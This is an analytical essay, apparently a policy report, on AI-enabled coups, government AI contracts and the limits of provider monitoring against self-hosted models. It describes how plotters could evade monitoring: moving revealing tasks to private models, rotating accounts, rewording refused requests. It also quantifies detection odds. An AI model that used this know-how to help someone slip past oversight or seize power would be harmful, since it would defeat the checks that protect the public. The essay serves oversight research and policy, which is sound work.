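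The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

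The California court accepted that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy, while the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce restrictions through training. Both can be right, because training affects how a model responds to certain kinds of request, wherever it runs, but doesn't let the developer see what people later ask it to do. A model that refuses to spy on a whole city might still summarise one resident's phone records, and then another's, if nothing in the request shows that the customer plans to go through everyone.

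Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon was planning a power grab, and OpenAI says the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. But the dispute shows what a government can do when a supplier insists on a limit. Even the court that ruled for Anthropic said the department was free to choose another vendor. A restriction in one company's contract therefore protects the public only if other capable suppliers insist on it too, or if the government doesn't want to give up that company's models. The government seems to have still wanted Anthropic's. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

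The negotiations also made the Pentagon's demands public. Newspapers were describing them by January, months before any court ruled. An agency that downloads an open-weight model has no terms to negotiate, so nobody outside learns that it wanted to avoid a restriction. But an agency whose supplier accepts its demands without complaint may also attract no attention.

There is also a good argument on the Pentagon's side. A company that could read an army's prompts and switch off its software would have dangerous power, which its chief executive could use in a coup. Anthropic's inability to reach Claude Gov protects the state from Anthropic's leaders but also removes a check on the state's leaders. Cleared inspectors who answer to the legislature could monitor the government's use of a model without being able to switch it off.

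### What OpenAI says it can see

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement from Claude Gov. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety systems around them, and its security-cleared engineers and researchers take part. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits, partly by running and updating classifiers.

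| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Broader than for commercial customers, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Automated monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
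| Can staff read prompts? | No | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Company staff involved in use | None needed once Anthropic has delivered the model | Engineers and safety researchers with clearances |
| If the customer breaks the terms | Anthropic can't shut the model down | OpenAI says it could terminate the contract |
| Basis for these claims | Facts undisputed in court | OpenAI's own account |

If the description is accurate, OpenAI has kept much more oversight than Anthropic had. But the company doesn't say whether anyone stores the prompts, for how long, or whether the classifiers compare one session with another. As the earlier comparison of safeguards showed, a classifier that checks each request alone would miss most of a power grab. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his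 opinion is not independent. OpenAI claims that other AI companies have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name them, and it was defending a deal that many people had criticised.

The contract's limits could also still permit a self-coup. OpenAI's red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. An officer who asks for a plan to surround the parliament building, and makes the decisions himself, crosses none of them. Uses must also be lawful, but the government's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether they are. The agreement prohibits domestic law enforcement unless it is allowed by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and by other laws. Congress has authorised exceptions to that act, including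 for putting down insurrections, and a president attempting a self-coup would have a strong reason to declare an insurrection.

OpenAI says that its contract holds the department to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if they change. However, the passages it has published give a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They name the surveillance rules without dates, and a president can rewrite one of them, Executive Order 12333, alone. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance on 2 March and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These changes narrow what the department may do, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for disagreement about data on Americans collected during other work.

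OpenAI's cleared staff may be a better safeguard than the wording, because a person can recognise a plan that no classifier has a category for. An engineer who helps a unit set up its system would probably learn what the system is for. But secrecy laws restrict whom the engineer can tell, and the department could withdraw the clearance. Such staff need a protected way to reach an inspector general, a court or a legislative committee if they are to be useful as witnesses.

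Forethought recommends that contracts with governments include rules against helping with coups. It also suggests that armed forces buy AI systems from several providers and that no single person control enough of those systems to stage a coup. It says that technically enforced terms of service are among the few protections a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov were not technically enforced. OpenAI says its terms are, but the government can end the contract and use someone else's model.

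### Inside the AI companies

An AI company's chief executive controls the company that would normally monitor their use of its models. The company also decides what to log, and who can read the logs, when staff use the unreleased, less restricted models that worry Forethought. This can work well against a junior engineer who misuses a model, because the security team can check the logs and the company can dismiss the engineer. It works badly against the people the security team reports to, who may be able to exempt their own accounts from logging or move the inquiry to someone loyal to them.

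Oversight can reveal a leader's misuse of a model only if someone records what the leader does with it, someone the leader can't dismiss reads the record, and that reader is free to tell people outside. Few current forms of oversight meet all three conditions, and most are aimed at what the model might do by itself or in the hands of customers.

Companies already disclose some things about models before release. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Outsiders then know that a powerful model exists, and some of them can use it for defence, which reduces the advantage of anyone who would otherwise have it to themselves. But they don't learn who inside the company has been using it or for what. Anthropic's published risk reports don't tell them this either, and the company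 writes those reports itself.

In September 2026 Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could learn that a model exists months before the public does, test whether it helps with a coup, and hear from worried employees. They might also notice a version with its refusals removed that only two people can use.

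But an evaluator's job is to study models, which doesn't require reading the chief executive's conversations with them. Whether evaluators would catch misuse by leaders depends on whether they can see logs of internal use, including the leaders' own, and whether they can publish findings without the company's approval. It also depends on who pays them and who can end their contracts. A chief executive planning to seize power could keep the evaluators busy with the next public model while using another one.

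Later that month the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord with Trump. According to the Associated Press, the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. An auditor checking whether controls exist could find that the company doesn't log executives' use, or that one person can approve their own access. Those findings would be valuable, but auditors usually test whether procedures work and sample the records, so they could miss a few hundred suspicious conversations among millions. A board committee can have real power because a board can dismiss a chief executive, but it has much less if the chief executive chose its members or controls the company's votes.

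The accord is voluntary, so a company could withdraw from it. Its overseer also answers to the president, so the accord is a weak protection if a head of state and the leaders of an AI company are working together. A government official might investigate a company that opposes the president more readily than one that supports him. Executives have some reason to worry about such treatment, since a federal court in the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism that same year.

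Reports on computing power would mainly help detect large projects. Forethought wants companies to share information about how they use their computing power, which could reveal the secret training of a new model. Running an existing model takes much less computing power. The 100 servers in the earlier estimate for 10,000 agents would be 0.2% of the capacity of a company with 50,000 such servers, and their use could easily go unnoticed among ordinary tests. So a chief executive could have agents do the office work of a power grab without visibly changing the company's totals.

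Forethought also recommends security that works even against senior executives, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to new capabilities for several independent groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access. It acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But removing them would take time, and other people would probably notice. For example, a chief executive who abolishes the rule requiring two people to approve access to an unrestricted model has to tell the engineers who maintain it.

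Those engineers and their colleagues may be the best witnesses available today. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case, although their employers compete with it. Employees can object to something that happens in a meeting or a corridor and never appears in a log. They will see less if, as Forethought expects, AI takes over more of the companies' research.

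## Which actors gain most?

A security agency in a poorer state probably gains most from running its own AI model. It already has police, jails and telephone records, but it has few analysts and little chance of a special arrangement with a leading AI company. A president in a rich state and the head of an AI company gain much less, because they can already use better models that no outside provider watches. A small group without money or political office gains a lot compared with what it had before, but is still very far from being able to take over a country.

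These are judgements about marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what the same actor could already do without it, so they depend heavily on the alternative. A private model is a very large improvement for an intelligence service that would otherwise search paper files by hand. For one that would otherwise use a hosted account, the main improvement is that nobody outside can read its prompts or close the account. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk while starting from different assumptions about the attacker. The baseline here is each actor's best realistic alternative today, including hosted AI, contractors and ordinary staff.

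### Six actors compared

Nobody has measured these gains, so the last column is a judgement.

| Actor | What limits it now | What a private model relieves | Other ways around provider monitoring | New exposure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government with a loyal security service | Officials, judges and soldiers who may refuse | Some office staff | Closed models on government networks, in a rich state; elsewhere, loyal staff or a friendly provider | Administrators, purchase records, logs that a later government can seize | Small in a rich state, larger elsewhere |
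| Security agency in a poorer state | Few engineers and analysts, little money | Analysts; dependence on a foreign supplier | Surveillance vendors | The few people able to maintain the system | Largest |
| Military officers planning a coup | Doubt about whether other units will follow; secrecy | A little planning and drafting | Paper and trusted colleagues | A machine full of plans | Small |
| Leaders of a frontier AI company | No legal authority, troops or state records | Almost nothing | Their own in-house models | Staff who notice an outside model in use | Smallest |
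| Rich private group or large firm | No legal authority, troops or state records | Employees who might talk | Exemptions for business customers; contractors | Technicians and suppliers | Medium for influence, small for taking power |
| Small group without money or office | Nearly everything | Writers, translators, some technical skill | Free, repeated or stolen accounts | Little, beyond the machine itself | Large for the group, small for the country |

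### Do incumbents gain most?

An incumbent has the data, the police and formal authority that officials recognise. One who lacks only people willing to do the work should gain more than anyone else from a model that does it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson makes a stronger version of this argument about future AI. He argues that human helpers can refuse and also expect an ideology or some other justification, which a leader wouldn't have to give to AI systems that simply follow his instructions.

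South Korea's failed self-coup is a useful test because President Yoon Suk Yeol already held office and had troops and time to prepare. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the special counsel who investigated him concluded that he had begun preparing by October 2023 at the latest (Asia News Network, *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*, 2025). The operation mobilised 4,479 soldiers and police (Asia Business Daily, *Counterintelligence Group Chat "Arrest Woo Won-sik, Lee Jae-myung, and Han Dong-hoon"*). One minister was later convicted of relaying orders to cut electricity and water to critical news organisations, but martial law ended before anyone carried out the orders (JURIST, *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*). Thousands of citizens gathered at the National Assembly, which voted the declaration down, and Yoon had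 to lift it after six hours (Michigan Public, 2025).

A private model would have helped Yoon with very little of this. None of these accounts suggests that he lacked people to draft decrees, and he lost because his troops didn't stop a vote. Provider monitoring wasn't much of an obstacle either, since he apparently prepared for more than a year without using AI and without being stopped by a warning. When people say that incumbents lack willing helpers, they may mean clerks or soldiers, and today's models can replace only some of the clerks.

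The argument that incumbents gain most is strongest for slow takeovers, which involve much more office work. Davidson's examples are Hungary and Venezuela, where leaders removed checks on their power over years. A government doing this has to keep track of which judges will retire soon, which officials talk to journalists and which local editors depend on state advertising. The staff who do that work have years to object or leak.

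The advantage of self-hosting gets weaker again once a government has removed most of the limits on its power. The Chinese police programme described earlier used local models and still involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Those staff were evidently willing, so for such a government a model saves wages and increases output but doesn't replace people who would refuse. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, or of a permanent version of the system they have, because their leaders start from such a strong position. But for the same reason, a self-hosted model adds less for them than for a leader who still has to worry about the civil service.

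### Rich states and poorer ones

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". A government that can make such deals gets stronger models than anyone can download. An open-weight model would mainly free it from the suppliers' conditions and from the risk that a supplier refuses to deliver the next version. A plotter in such a government might value that, but the gain is modest.

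Few AI companies would offer the same arrangement to the intelligence service of a military junta. The service's alternatives are a surveillance vendor, a hosted service in a friendly country, or analysts it may not be able to find or pay. In the Mali case, local models let the agency keep its platform after Anthropic closed the account. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also seen other actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Every surveillance case in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the newer Fable or Mythos-class models. Such work therefore doesn't need the best model on sale, and it gives little protection that open-weight models lag the best ones by some months.

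The local models account for only part of the Malian agency's platform, though, since Claude did most of the engineering. They let the agency operate the platform without depending on foreign companies. That is still a larger gain than any other actor in the table gets, because the agency already had everything else it needed to act on a dossier.

Davidson considers whether AI companies should refuse to sell to countries at high risk of an AI-enabled coup. He worries that this would only delay those countries' access to powerful AI, because China would eventually develop it and sell it to autocracies. Refusing to sell no longer delays access to AI for ordinary office work, since a security agency can download an adequate model. It may still be useful to delay access to more advanced systems, especially military ones.

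### Officers and executives

Military plotters have armed supporters but can't be sure that other armed people will stay out of the way. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them. According to Davidson, a tenth of an army can prevail even if the other soldiers would prefer the old government, provided they don't know how many others share that preference.

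The paperwork for such a plan is only a few pages long. A private model would let the officers get advice on timing or wording without telling a staff officer or a provider, which is useful but rarely decisive. They could need it more after taking power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that was so unpopular throughout society that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. Today's downloadable models could answer letters during a civil service strike, but they couldn't keep buses running.

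Running a model privately doesn't remove the evidence that officers leave on their own devices. Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the unit responsible for blocking the South Korean parliament, noted preparations for martial law on his phone, and prosecutors used the notes when they indicted him, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memo from the Day Before Martial Law*. Investigators say the head of the presidential bodyguards asked ChatGPT about martial law and the dissolution of parliament two hours before President Yoon declared martial law. His lawyer says he asked the questions after the declaration. Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President’s Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About ‘Martial Law’* (2025) indicates that a forensic examination of digital records uncovered the questions, and doesn't mention any report from OpenAI. A similar examination could have uncovered questions to a private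 model.

Self-hosting is far better at keeping a provider from warning of a coup than at protecting officers from prosecutors after a failed one. Most plotters would care more about preventing the warning, since prosecutors are unlikely to pursue them if they win. But OpenAI apparently gave no warning in this case, and three ChatGPT questions on one evening would have given it very little reason to.

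The leaders of a frontier AI company have the least to gain, because they already have better models that outsiders can't see. They lack troops and legal authority, and an open-weight model supplies neither. It also wouldn't help them hide a secret loyalty in AI that the armed forces use. Davidson points out that a tester with a new method could discover such a loyalty years later if somebody had kept a copy of the weights.

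An open-weight model could become useful to executives at AI companies if their companies started logging how leaders use internal models. An executive could then do the most compromising paperwork on a private machine with a weaker model. A president could do the same if the legislature began inspecting the government's use of AI on classified networks. Open-weight models add little for these actors today, partly because their other access to AI is so poorly monitored.

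### Do outsiders gain most?

The rival argument starts from the same poor oversight. Before capable open-weight models existed, rich governments and AI companies could use powerful AI without an outside provider watching, and hardly anyone else could. Publishing the weights gave everybody else an ability that those governments and companies already had. This is largely right about access to AI, but whether it makes outsiders more dangerous depends on what else they lack.

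Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs both armed support and competent office work, and that the chances of getting each are independent. An incumbent has a 50% chance of armed support and a 40% chance of managing the office work, so the chance of success is 20%. A private model raises the chance of managing the office work to 80%, and the chance of success to 40%. A small group has a 0.1% chance of armed support and a 10% chance of managing the office work, so its chance of success is 0.01%. The same model raises its chance of managing the office work to 80%, and its chance of success to 0.08%.

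Although the small group's chance has risen eightfold and the incumbent's has only doubled, the incumbent has gained 20 percentage points and the group 0.07. It would take about 290 such groups to add as much danger as one incumbent. That number isn't absurd, because angry small groups far outnumber presidents with loyal police. Whether outsiders add more danger overall therefore depends on how many of them would try and on whether 0.1% is anywhere near right. If the incumbent already had a closed model on a government network, its office figure would already have been 80% and the open-weight model would have added nothing.

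Outsiders have used hosted AI for politics with mixed results. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who made fake news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, apparently without direction from the party, and Anthropic found no sign that they reached a wide audience. He rotated among 29 Claude accounts, which already gave him a partial way around monitoring. With a self-hosted model, he would not have needed those accounts or eventually been banned, but he would still have had to find an audience.

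A network that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition organisation, collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, occupation, politics and likely arrest history. It also had an AI agent imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. The network built something like a secret police file without access to state records, but it had no police force to act on the information.

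Armed groups seem to have done little with AI so far. In Mali, the jihadist coalition JNIM has published some AI-generated posters, but researchers at the Timbuktu Institute called its use "still limited" and found the most sophisticated use among Russian actors (Africanews, *Mali's information war is increasingly being shaped by AI*, 2026). JNIM has fighters and could download the same models as anyone else, so the difference probably comes from money, skill and interest. allAfrica also reports that advanced military uses of AI by armed groups in the region are still mostly a future possibility. The researchers relied mostly on propaganda, which wouldn't reveal private uses such as sorting supply lists on a laptop.

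The best evidence for the outsiders' side comes from hacking. Anthropic says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state and individual operations, and that a hacktivist and several criminals each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. Outsiders can therefore steal some of the data that incumbents already hold. These criminals used Claude, sometimes with stolen credentials, which again suggests that small groups have fairly good alternatives to a private model.

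A rich private group is the more worrying outsider because it can buy what it lacks. Davidson's historical example is the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. A language model couldn't have supplied the officers the company needed, but it can do much of the work of preparing public opinion. Anthropic caught a platform with clear links to BBS Bilisim, an Istanbul technology company. The platform targeted voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies with about a thousand fake accounts and false dossiers on an opposition politician. Claude refused several requests, but the operators reworded them and continued. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread into real communities.

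With a private model, the operators would not have had to work around refusals, and no AI provider could have closed their account, though the social networks could still have removed the fake profiles. Firms like this also make private technology available to incumbents, who can hire one instead of running a model themselves. The people behind the platform sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

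### A classification made for other threats

Zhang's classification describes people who might misuse AI for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It rates them on six attributes (technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time), each divided into four or five tiers. Three of these attributes apply to politics with little change. The half-million-dollar server from the earlier estimate falls in the middle tier for money ($50,000 to $1 million), which also includes the September 11 attacks. A hundred such servers fall in the top tier, above $10 million. Zhang also separates infrastructure that an actor owns, such as a ministry's own server, from infrastructure that an intermediary can take away, such as a rented one.

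However, the classification does not distinguish well between political actors. A president and the owner of a large industrial company could both reach the top tier for organisation, infrastructure, money and time, but only the president can order the police to close a newspaper. Zhang's classification has no attribute for legal authority, armed force or the loyalty of subordinates, because a person making a weapon in a laboratory may need none of them.

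Zhang's tiers for organisation also rank actors in an order that doesn't suit a conspiracy. The bottom tier is a single person or a handful of people, and the top tier is an institution with at least a hundred members and formal records. A large organisation is better at long research projects, but in a plot against the constitution each member is a possible witness and the records are evidence. A private model appeals to plotters partly because it lets them stay small.

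Zhang's idea that evaluators should state whom they have in mind before they test a model is still very useful here. Zhang's radicalised microbiologist already knows the science and would mostly want help with planning, whereas a criminal gang with money but little knowledge of its targets would want the model to supply that knowledge. Similarly, an interior ministry knows how the state issues a decree and wants cheap labour, but an outsider first has to learn which office does what. A test of whether a model helps "a coup plotter" would mix up these two kinds of plotter.

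Zhang designed the classification so that others can add attributes. Adding legal authority, command of armed people and access to state records would distinguish most of the actors in the table. A fourth attribute, the number of people who could stop the plan by refusing to cooperate, would distinguish a president facing an independent civil service from one who has already replaced it.

### Opponents can run the same models

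Davidson describes an executive coup as a long struggle between a leader and the institutions that limit him, so it matters whether he can cut his opponents off from AI. A government can press a hosted provider to close an opposition party's account or hand over its prompts, but it can't easily withdraw a model the party has already downloaded. It would also have to seize the party's machine to read the prompts sent to that model.

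Opponents also have plenty of work that a modest model can do. Suppose somebody leaks 40,000 pages from a ministry to a newspaper. At 500 tokens a page, that is 20 million tokens. A single computer that reads 1,000 tokens a second could read them all in under six hours and list every page that mentions a particular judge. The reporters would still have to check the pages, but the documents would never leave the building. A court could also use a private model on sealed files, and a legislator's two assistants could use one to compare a 300-page emergency bill with existing law overnight.

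The benefit of self-hosting for these people depends on where they live. In a country with independent courts and several AI companies, a newspaper can usually get a better model from a provider, and it has less reason to fear that the provider will report it to the government. Under a government that controls or can intimidate the available providers, a self-hosted model may be the only safe one. A smaller state has a similar reason to host its own model. If its election commission depends on a foreign company's AI, the company or its home government can cut off or change the service in the middle of a campaign.

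Davidson suggests that AI systems from two developers could audit each other for secret loyalties, and that armed forces could let one system control a robot and give the other the power to shut it down. A parliament or smaller state that buys a closed assistant could use a downloaded model from a different developer to check it for suspicious behaviour. However, questioning a system from outside can miss a hidden loyalty, as happened in tests on small models.

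The leader still has advantages that no model can give his opponents. Davidson points out that their AI could analyse and recommend, but would have no formal authority to act within the state or control over military hardware. South Korea's legislators did have the authority to end martial law by a vote. A model could have drafted their motion, but only members who got into the chamber could pass it. Opponents who obey the law also have less data to give a model than a security service has. Some opponents break the law, as the fake Iranian activist shows, and they will also control the police if they win power.

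## How much protection do provider safeguards still give?

Provider safeguards still catch many people, including some who work for capable states. They do very little against someone who keeps a whole project on private machines. Many projects use a hosted model for only some of the work, and the protection then depends on which parts the provider can see and whether anyone acts in time.

### The argument that monitoring is futile

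A sceptic can argue that monitoring across many requests will end up covering only careless plotters, while the provider stores the private text of millions of customers who have done nothing wrong. Each step of a power grab looks ordinary, so only the pattern can reveal the plan. But AI companies publicly explain that they look for such patterns, so anyone planning something serious will know about the monitoring. They will switch to downloadable models, which are already good enough for most of the office work.

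Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. These actors also have the best chance of taking over a state.

The sceptic is right about a plotter who is careful, patient and well funded. But the sceptic also assumes that serious plotters are always careful, and that they either avoid monitored providers entirely or rely on them entirely. The known cases often contradict both assumptions.

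### Capable people who stayed

Anthropic describes a hacking operation whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and connects it to the group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers pursued more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen mail. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The hackers used Claude even though people with these skills could almost certainly run their own model.

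Well-funded operators don't always leave AI providers either. Another operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Its operator had a private platform, but the platform ran on Claude. Hundreds of sessions began from the same file, which described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

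Publicity about earlier bans hasn't stopped such groups from using hosted models. Four months after OpenAI described the campaign against Takaichi, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) announced bans on two more clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a Russian cluster promoting a supposed expert institute based in Israel. The people behind these accounts may be different from those OpenAI banned before, so the bans don't show that any particular group came back.

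Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Medium- and high-risk users made up 33% of the cases in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Their share would probably have fallen if they had been leaving Anthropic much faster than lower-risk users.

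But the share could have risen even if many people had stopped using Claude, since it counts only those who were still using it. Anthropic also says it chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they contained enough detail to analyse.

Nothing indicates that any of these people were plotting against their own government. Their behaviour shows that skill and money alone don't make people leave a monitored provider, but it is much weaker evidence of how officers planning a coup would act, because they have far more to fear.

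### What leaving costs

A self-hosted model can fail in ways that its owner doesn't notice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI use on cybercrime forums, relied on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to sort 97,895 forum threads into five categories. The researchers chose it to keep their data under their control. Its results looked acceptable in a trial on 100 threads. After the full run, which took four days, the researchers found that about 80% of the threads it had marked as relevant really were, but that it had put almost all of them in the wrong category.

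A faction that used such a model to sort officials into loyal, doubtful and hostile might discover the problem only when it started arresting people. A larger model would probably do much better, and the researchers say that further training and better instructions could have helped theirs. Somebody would still have to check the results, and anyone who did would be a possible witness.

The other reason to stay with a hosted model is to get help building a complicated system. The group in northern Yemen that developed guided rockets with Claude test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A provider may therefore get another chance to examine a project whenever something breaks.

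The advantage of hosted models shrinks as downloadable models improve, and a group that starts now might finish a first version of its system privately. Hosted models will still attract people who are in a hurry or whose project is unusually difficult, but a ministry that wants a searchable database of officials is unlikely to have either reason to use one.

### How quickly does the chance of exposure fall?

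A small calculation shows what a provider loses when part of a project moves to a private model. It is only an illustration, because nobody has published the figures needed to do it properly. Suppose that each task the provider can see has a probability *p* of exposing the project, and that the tasks are independent, so that missing one makes the provider no more likely to miss the next. The probability that a single task reveals nothing is 1 − *p*. The probability that none of *n* tasks reveals anything is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of exposure is:

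1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each visible task independently has a 2% chance of exposing the project, a project with 200 visible tasks has about a 98% chance of exposure. Moving half the tasks to a private model lowers that to about 87%, and leaving only 20 visible lowers it to about 33%. On these assumptions, a plotter has to hide almost all the tasks before the risk becomes small.

Exposure is less likely if the hidden tasks are the most revealing ones. Suppose the 100 tasks that stay with the provider are routine translations and formatting, each with a 0.005 probability of exposing the project. The chance of exposure is then about 39%, compared with 87% in the earlier case, although the provider sees the same number of tasks. A provider that still handles half of a project's requests may therefore give much less than half of the protection it originally did.

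Real tasks do differ this much. In a case linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, a user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. According to OpenAI, the same user sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests, and the most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. An investigator can learn more from one such document than from a hundred translated news items.

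The most doubtful assumption is that the chance of detecting each task is independent of the others. Anthropic admits that in one of its cases involving Chinese security bodies, Claude complied "across many sessions without intervention". If a provider's checks don't recognise a kind of work the first time, they will probably miss it the fiftieth time too. The second column of figures in the table below therefore assumes a 50% chance that the checks can't recognise the project at all, and otherwise a 0.04 probability of detecting each task, which keeps the average at 0.02.

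Links between tasks can also help the provider, because two requests that are harmless separately may be suspicious together, such as one for a list of judges' home addresses and one for a timetable for closing roads. The last column assumes that only pairs of tasks reveal anything, and that each pair does so with a probability of 0.0002. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* tasks, which is 19,900 for 200 tasks but only 4,950 for 100.

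| Tasks the provider sees | Independent tasks | 50% chance that the checks can't recognise the project | Only pairs of tasks are telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 63% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 4% |

If the provider's main weakness is that it fails to recognise the project from the tasks it sees, moving half the tasks to self-hosted models barely reduces protection, and better checks would help more than seeing more tasks. If detection depends mainly on combining tasks, which is the purpose of cross-session detection, protection falls faster than the simple formula suggests. Both effects are probably present, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is larger.

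Exposure also has to come before the group acts. If tasks are independent and *p* = 0.02, the chance of exposure passes 50% at the 35th visible task. If *p* = 0.005, it passes 50% at the 139th. A group that needs only 60 visible tasks before it acts would probably be exposed in the first case but probably not in the second.

A provider can raise *p* by treating more requests as suspicious, but it will also get more false alarms. If its checks wrongly flag one ordinary request in a thousand, an honest ministry that sends 10,000 requests a year will cause about ten false alarms. Reviewers who get alarms from hundreds of ministries may start dismissing the alarms.

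### When providers share leads

People who use several AI services leave only part of the evidence with each one. If two providers each see 100 of the 200 tasks and never compare them, the number of pairs in the last column of the table falls from 19,900 to 9,900, and the chance of exposure falls from 98% to 86%. Providers could recover some of that difference by comparing suspicious accounts.

In at least one case, OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its platform after an earlier removal. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing batches of exactly 50 political posts in Kenya, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise shops.

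The tip worked, but it exposed only a small operation. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, and the posts didn't reach real people outside the network of fake accounts and local influencers. The case shows that one company can help another find an operation the other had missed, but not that this would work against a ministry or an army.

Public reports can have the same effect as private tips. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to the people behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed report for the connection. The operators had switched from one American company's model to another's, which is cheaper than buying a server but still lets a provider monitor them.

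If companies share tips and several of them act on the same mistaken one, an opposition campaigner could lose access to every good AI service in the same week. Anthropic did its own investigation in the Kenyan case before it removed the account, which is the right safeguard. Governments may also send tips, and a government trying to entrench itself would readily describe its critics as a coordinated network.

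When someone runs tasks privately, providers can share with each other only the traces that reach their own services. For example, the Chinese police user asked ChatGPT to polish reports that mentioned local models. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes users who had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and also asked it to research further automation with DeepSeek. A provider that sees such a request learns that the project may be about to move, and can share what it knows with other providers while the account is still active.

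### Detecting, preventing, delaying and proving

Provider safeguards may protect in four ways. They may detect a project, meaning that somebody outside it learns it exists. They may also prevent it, delay it, or leave evidence that a court can use afterwards. The campaign against Takaichi was detected but not prevented, since it ran despite ChatGPT's refusal.

| How the project uses AI | Detection | Prevention | Delay | Later evidence |
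|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model throughout | Possible at any stage | Possible if the provider acts before the work is finished | Until the user opens another account or finds another model | Stored text, for as long as the provider keeps it, plus account and payment records |
| Hosted model to build, private model to operate | Possible during building and repairs | Only before a working version exists | Repairs and new features | Records of the design but few of its use |
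| Private model throughout | None by a provider | None, except refusals that the user hasn't removed | The time needed to buy and set up the machines | Whatever is left on the machines |
| Closed model with no outside monitoring | Weak or none | Withdrawal of the model, if the contract and technology allow it | Loss of the next version | Whatever the customer or company has chosen to keep |

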